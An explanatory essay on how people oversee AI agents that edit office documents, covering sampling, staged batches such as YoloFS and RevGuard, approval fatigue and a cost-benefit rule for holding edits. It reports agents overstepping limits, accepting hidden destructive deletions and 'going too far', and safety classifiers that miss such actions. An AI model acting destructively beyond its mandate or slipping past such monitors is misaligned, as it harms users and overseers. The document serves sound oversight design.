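With sampling, a reviewer examines some of the edits to judge whether to trust the rest. The manager could review 30 of the 600 edits in the same 36 minutes she needed for the single policy. Her chance of seeing a bad edit depends on how she chooses the 30 and where the errors are.

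| Bad edits among the 600 | Chance of seeing at least one in 30 random edits | Chance in all 30 edits from two random files |
|---|---|---|
| 40, one in each file | 88% | 100% |
| 15, all in one file | 54% | 5% |
| One | 5% | 5% |

The bottom two rows matter most because DELEGATE-52 suggests that severe damage may be concentrated in a few documents. People who spot-check tend to open a file or two and read them through. Drawing the same number of edits from all 40 files makes it about ten times as likely that the sample includes part of a ruined file. Neither method is good at finding a single lost exemption. These figures are only the chances that she sees a bad edit, and she still has to recognise it.

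She can use a sample to judge whether the batch as a whole is sound, so she should decide beforehand what a bad result means. If she finds one bad edit in 30 and corrects only that one, about 20 similar ones probably remain among the other 570. She would do better to have the agent look for the same mistake everywhere, or to review that whole type of edit herself.

People seem to inspect an agent's work selectively rather than at random. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of a tool that records a coding agent's steps usually started from an overview and opened only the details that concerned them, often to answer a specific question. This is an efficient way to investigate a suspicion, but it wouldn't lead anyone to the missing exemption, because nobody had a question about it. It makes sense to aim some checks at large deletions or unexpected files and choose others at random.

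### Holding the whole batch

A staged batch lets the agent make edits that depend on each other, because its earlier edits have already taken effect in its own copy of the files. The agent can change the definition, count the remote workers and update the budget without waiting for approval, while colleagues still see the old files.

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user commits them. When the agent opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the contents to a separate store and sends the changes there. It also records deletions and renamings without carrying them out on the originals. The agent sees a single set of files with all its changes included. At the end, the user sees the net result, so a sentence that the agent rewrote five times appears as one change. The user can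 commit the result, discard it, or leave it staged for later, but the agent can't commit anything itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent detects a problem, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. Discarding the batch can't undo the exposure of a secret, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

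To test this, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 ordinary-looking jobs, each with a hidden destructive side effect. One command, for example, was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage in the remaining three, but the changes stayed in the staged layer, where the user could still reject them.

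The agent had also seen the changes in those three jobs and judged them part of the task. In one, a script copied a program to a new location and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took for normal behaviour. In the other two, a script reset configuration files, and the new settings looked reasonable. Staging leaves the user with the least obvious errors, since the agent has already removed many of the obvious ones. The researchers used a scripted program in place of real users, so it is unknown whether a user would have rejected these changes.

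They also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. These counts include only requests that held up the agent, not the final review, which would take longer than all the requests if the user read the changes properly. Codex also needed the user 0.4 times per task without YoloFS, because it ran commands in a restricted area first.

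The 11 test projects had at most 41 lines of code each, so an unexpected deletion was easy to notice. It would be easier to miss among 600 edits. The principle should apply to office files too, but the separate layer would also have to hold comments, formulas and links between documents.

Colleagues may also edit shared files while the batch waits. If each of the 40 files has a 5% chance of being edited in that time, the chance that at least one changes is 87%. As with a single document, the software can refuse the agent's changes or try to merge them. With a batch, it can also commit the other files and hold back the one that changed, but then a budget might use the new definition while a policy still has the old one.

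RevGuard commits only the exact result it checked in a preview. If the files have changed since then, the agent has to refresh its work or give up. Chen and colleagues compared this with Git's merging method. Across 180 runs, Git merged the changes without a conflict 176 times, but 123 of the faults the researchers had planted got through. Git handled simultaneous edits well, but it had no record of which changes the user had authorised. In 360 runs with contracts on the same tasks, none of the planted faults got through. The tests covered only small edits to academic documents and known types of fault, and the contracts don't check whether the new text is true.

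### One decision about 600 edits

A staged batch replaces hundreds of interruptions with one review at the end, which could easily bring back rubber-stamping. If the manager sets aside an hour to review 600 edits, she has six seconds for each. The students who accepted all eight suggestions in the experiment by Tao and colleagues took slightly longer than that. She would also have strong reason to approve the batch, because the work looks finished and discarding it would throw away about 560 good edits to get rid of 40 bad ones.

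Zhong and colleagues argue that a final review produces fewer and better-informed decisions. They have a point about the information, since in 31 of the 290 reports they collected, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. A list of changed files is much easier to judge. But neither their experiments nor those on RevGuard had people review a large batch, so nobody has shown that reviewers catch more errors in a final review.

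How the software presents the batch probably matters a great deal. Suppose 550 of the 600 edits replace "at least one day" with "at least two days", and the other 50 are all different. The manager could check the rule once, look through the list of places where the agent applied it, and spend an hour on the other 50. That would be a real review, and it would take much less than 12 hours. She could still miss an old letter that quotes the former definition and should not have been changed, so the list needs to show enough of each sentence for her to notice.

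She also needs an option besides committing or discarding everything. If she rejects an edit, the agent could revise everything that depends on it in the staged copy, then show her only the resulting changes. The agent would have to do some extra work, but she wouldn't have to choose between accepting 40 errors and wasting a day.

### From approving to watching

Programmers who often use agents tend to stop approving each step. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic analysis, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

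Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The interpretation is reasonable, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may have trusted it more from the start, and they may give it harder work. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

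*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the same progression inside one company. Developers began in a mode that required approval, watched how the agent behaved, and let it work alone as their confidence grew. The team regards approval as temporary support that people drop when they are ready. That may be right for common mistakes, which a new user will soon encounter. It is riskier for rare, severe mistakes, because someone can have 50 good sessions before seeing one.

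Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, 87% of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones. The longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

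It isn't clear whether people who watch the AI less closely as it works make up for it by reviewing the result more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and action approval separately. Little is known about whether the same developer is careful about both.

Monitoring would be harder for the manager than for a programmer. Excel lets her watch Copilot's changes and press Stop, but an agent can edit cells faster than she can read them. A programmer can sometimes wait for a failed test before stepping in. When an agent removes a condition from a standard letter, there is no failed test to alert her, and the letter goes out to the next employee who asks for it.

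## When should an edit wait for approval?

Holding an edit for approval makes sense when the loss that a review is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made this kind of comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that assisted users of the Outlook email program. For each message a user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

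To choose between these options, Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. The values here are invented.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each is. If there is a 50% chance she wants an appointment, filling it in is worth 0.5, asking 0.7 and doing nothing 0.6, so LookOut should ask. With these values, it should do nothing when the chance is below 40%, ask between 40% and 75%, and fill in the appointment above 75%.

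The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment is more annoying, so the threshold for acting should be higher. If she is in a hurry, not getting help is worse, so the threshold can be lower. Horvitz also let users set the values or the thresholds. When LookOut couldn't identify a time, it opened the most likely week in the calendar instead of guessing. An editing agent could leave a comment on the date of the old agreement instead of changing it.

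The uncertainty in LookOut was about what the user wanted, which the user could be relied on to know. Here, the manager has already told the agent what she wants, and the uncertainty is about whether each edit is right. She may misjudge an edit when she reviews it, and if she does, someone may still notice the error later. A rule for when edits should wait for approval has to account for both possibilities.

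### A simple rule

The rule needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the edit is bad.
- s is the reviewer's catch rate for bad edits.
- d is the chance that someone notices a bad edit in time once it is in the file.
- L is the loss if nobody does.
- R is the cost of repairing the edit if somebody does.
- c is the cost of reviewing the edit.

If the agent applies a bad edit at once, it costs R when someone notices in time and L when nobody does. The expected loss from an edit is therefore p × [(1 − d) × L + d × R]. Reviewing the edit first removes a share s of that loss but costs c, so waiting pays when:

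p × s × [(1 − d) × L + d × R] > c

Suppose 2% of edits are bad, the reviewer catches half of them, and people notice 70% of applied errors in time. An error costs $10 to repair if somebody notices it in time and $500 if nobody does. A 30-second review costs about $0.33 if the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour. Waiting for approval then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × (0.3 × $500 + 0.7 × $10), or $1.57 per edit, which is more than the review costs. Waiting would still save money if each review took 1.2 minutes, the average for the manager's full review, and cost $0.80.

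These figures are only an illustration, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change to the example | Loss prevented per edit | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.57 | Wait |
| Catch rate of 10% | $0.31 | Apply at once, by a small margin |
| Repair cost of $1 | $1.51 | Wait |
| Loss of $20 if nobody notices in time | $0.13 | Apply at once |
| 90% of applied errors noticed in time | $0.59 | Wait |
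| 0.4% of edits bad | $0.31 | Apply at once, by a small margin |

Making repairs ten times cheaper hardly changes the result, because $1.50 of the $1.57 comes from errors that nobody notices in time. A better undo feature is therefore a weak reason to apply edits at once. A change report that helps people notice errors would reduce the cost more, but in this example people would have to notice more than 95% of errors in time for applying edits at once to be the better choice.

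The result for a 10% catch rate assumes that the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each edit. Clicking through in five seconds costs only about $0.06, so review would be worthwhile even at a 10% catch rate. Review is least worthwhile when the reviewer is slow and can't recognise the errors.

A similar rule appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads figures from financial documents. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting a figure with the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain after review. It doesn't account for people noticing accepted errors later. Ignoring later detection in the example would raise the benefit of waiting from $1.57 to $5, which overstates the case for approval wherever people do catch errors later.

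### Finding the numbers

An organisation will usually know what a reviewer's time costs, but the other quantities are harder to estimate. In the example, holding edits for approval stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.42% of them are bad, or one in 240. A run of good edits is weak evidence that an agent has reached that level. The paper on financial documents gives a rule of thumb that after n independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 good edits, it could still be 3%. The organisation would need about 700 good edits in a row to show that the rate was below 0.42%, and more if many of them came from the same template, because such edits tend to be right or wrong together.

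A 2% error rate may also be too low an estimate for harder work. In *WordEval* (2026), a test of editing in Word, human evaluators checked 258 valid documents produced by agents and found that 91 of them (35%) did not follow the instructions. A 2% error rate per edit would produce about that many failures if each document needed 20 edits. But only some of the instructions combined several edits, so the error rate per edit was probably much higher.

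*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using planted errors to measure reviewers' catch rate under their normal workload, and setting a maximum review load for each person. If the agent produces more than that, the organisation should slow it down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The simple rule treats each review separately, so it could justify 600 reviews in one afternoon, even though the catch rate would probably fall long before the last one.

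### What the rule leaves out

Delay can make review cost more than it saves, because people keep using the old text while a good edit waits. If an outdated date in the policy does $2 of harm before the manager reviews the correction, that loss exceeds the $1.57 that review saves.

Reviewers also reject good edits. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. The students who only had to accept or reject suggestions rejected 19% of the good ones. If good edits are worth $5 each and the manager rejects 19% of them, she loses about $0.93 per edit, which is most of the net benefit of waiting.

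The rule also treats errors as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a formula in which errors spread, so each unreviewed action does more harm when a larger share of the others goes unreviewed. In its example, the burden of reviewing an action is three times the harm expected from the action before errors spread. If errors didn't spread, it would be best to review nothing, but because they do, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions.

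In a long task, the timing of the review matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to tasks in which one mistake spoils every later step. Its model sets checkpoints to minimise the total time spent confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In a test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints.

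Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model also includes only time, although a wrong figure in a budget can do much more harm than the loss of the minutes it takes to redo.

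Sometimes a person has to approve an edit, regardless of the expected harms and benefits, because someone must be accountable for it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that assesses small-business loans. The agent only makes recommendations, a bank officer makes the final decision, and the system keeps a log for regulators. The officer's approval doesn't show that they judged the application well, but it gives the applicant someone to hold responsible.

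The rule also adds up burdens regardless of who bears them. The manager spends the review time, while staff hired before 2020 bear most of the loss if the exemption disappears. If she counts only the burden on herself, she will review too little.

Users who can't judge the content of an edit have a low catch rate, so the rule would often favour applying the edit at once. That makes sense for trivial edits, but important ones should go to someone who can judge them. For example, a change to a pension formula should wait for someone who understands the formula, rather than being approved by a new employee or applied without review.

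### Four edits

The rule gives different results for four common kinds of edit. The figures are again invented, and readers with better ones can use those instead.

| | Formatting a private draft | A clause in a contract | A formula in a shared forecast | Overwriting existing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the edit is bad | 5% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Applied errors noticed in time | 95% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
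| Loss if not noticed in time | $5 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $300 |
| Repair cost | $1 | $50 | $40 | $5 |
| Loss that waiting prevents | $0.05 | $300 | $7.42 | $1.69 |
| Cost of review | $0.10 | $10 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Better design | Apply at once | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The agent can format the private draft without waiting for approval, even though this edit is the most likely to be bad. The author will see a wrong heading style as she works, and nobody else will rely on the draft. Approval would catch most of the mistakes, but preventing them is worth less than ten cents.

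The contract clause should wait for approval even if the reviewer catches few errors. With these figures, a lawyer who caught only one bad edit in 40 would still justify the $10 cost. Errors need to be caught before the contract is signed, because restoring an earlier version of the file afterwards doesn't change what the parties agreed. A lawyer who always compares the final text with the previous draft before signing might raise the share of errors noticed in time to 95%. Waiting would then prevent a loss of about $31, which is still more than the $10 cost, but by a much smaller margin.

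The forecast formula should also wait, but approving it on its own may not help much. The manager approved a correct formula in her budget but rejected the change to the growth rate that belonged with it. She needs to see the connected edits together, with the total before and after. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) suggests a similar approach for financial data but doesn't test it. The model would present all the knock-on changes before applying any, and users could mark critical items in advance. Anthropic also advises against using Claude for Excel for calculations that matter to an audit unless someone verifies them.

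Software can do part of this checking and may not need to hold the edit meanwhile. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested automatic checks on the numbers in papers that an AI agent was revising. Refusing an edit that failed the check worked no better than giving the agent feedback, and took more than twice as many turns because the agent had to try again. This fits the rule, since waiting adds little when a check reliably catches the error straight away, though people reading change reports catch errors much less reliably.

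Overwriting data is the hardest case to decide because it covers such different edits. If the agent replaces a typed figure with another plausible one, few people will notice, so the edit should wait. If the manager asks it to replace last month's sales figures with this month's, she has already asked for the overwriting, and a warning for each cell would be useless. She could instead approve the source and the range once. Filling an empty cell can do as much harm as overwriting a full one if formulas use the empty cell. A warning about overwriting therefore protects well against losing old data but is only a rough guide to which edits are harmful.

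### Holding only the risky edits

These results favour a mixed design, in which the agent applies some edits at once and holds others for approval. Word's preview for shared documents and the overwrite warning in Claude for Excel are simple examples. For agent products in general, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes rules that users set in advance from systems that estimate the risk of each action and ask only when it exceeds a threshold. Huang and Zhou describe a combination in which software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how easily someone could reverse them and how much damage they could do.

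*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five grounds for interrupting an agent: the action is irreversible, it affects other people or outside systems, it is expensive, it is new in that context, or the agent is unsure what the user meant. Most of these correspond to terms in the rule. New tasks and unclear requests make a bad edit more likely, and wider effects increase the loss. But the list doesn't include the catch rate, so following it could send an edit to someone who can't judge it.

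A mixed design is likely to bring a large gain. Suppose the agent makes 600 edits, and an unnoticed mistake could cost $500 in each of 60 edits and $20 in each of the other 540. The other figures are the same as in the first example.

| Design | Edits reviewed | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply everything at once | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hold everything | 600 | $198 | $164 | −$34 |
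| Hold the 60 high-stakes edits | 60 | $20 | $94 | $74 |
| Hold edits that imperfect software labels high-stakes | 73 | $24 | $84 | $60 |

The last row is for software that misses 14% of the high-stakes edits and wrongly flags 4% of the others. These assumed error rates come from Yan's test of a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, so they may be too low or too high for edits. Still, a mixed design can be worthwhile even when the labels are quite imperfect.

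Fewer prompts might also make people less likely to turn approval off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses. In 80 of them, users had made approval automatic, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. But Yan's results suggested that fewer requests may not make people judge each one more carefully.

### Wrong labels and unpredictable agents

The strongest objection to a mixed design is that it may mislabel the edits that matter. An agent that cut the exemption had probably treated it as unimportant, so it would probably label the cut as routine condensing and apply it at once. If the software missed half of the bad high-stakes edits, the net benefit in the last row would fall from $60 to about $26.

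A separate model can do the labelling, but it makes mistakes too. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers the check a big improvement for people who had turned approval off, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. In *WordEval*, an AI judge passed 12% of the edited documents that most human evaluators had failed.

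Asking a person whenever the software is unsure helps only a little. In Yan's test, this reduced the share of tools that could get past a rule from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model had made the remaining errors confidently.

Mixed designs can also confuse people. If the agent applies 29 of the manager's edits and holds one, she may think the policy is finished and never open the remaining suggestion. She may also assume that somebody has checked the other 29 because they have no warning. In Yan's study, people felt about equally in control under all three designs, although the designs blocked different amounts of unwanted action. People may therefore feel safer than they are, but the study didn't test office edits.

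The agent may also behave inconsistently. Yan's model classified ten difficult tools by what they did, ten times each, and gave five of them different labels on different runs. An office agent with the same problem might hold a change to a contract on Monday and apply a similar one on Tuesday. Even consistent behaviour can seem arbitrary if it doesn't match the user's sense of risk. Zhou and colleagues found that people expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed easy, although agents often got it wrong. They warn that frequent checks on such a task may feel disruptive even when the error rate justifies them.

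The agent would be more predictable if it decided which edits to hold using facts that users can see. For example, it could hold every edit to a signed contract, a locked sheet, or a passage someone has marked as important. Such rules are cruder than a risk score, and they will hold some harmless edits and miss some bad ones. But the manager could know before she makes a request whether its edits will wait, and she could mark the exemption as important herself if she remembered it was there.
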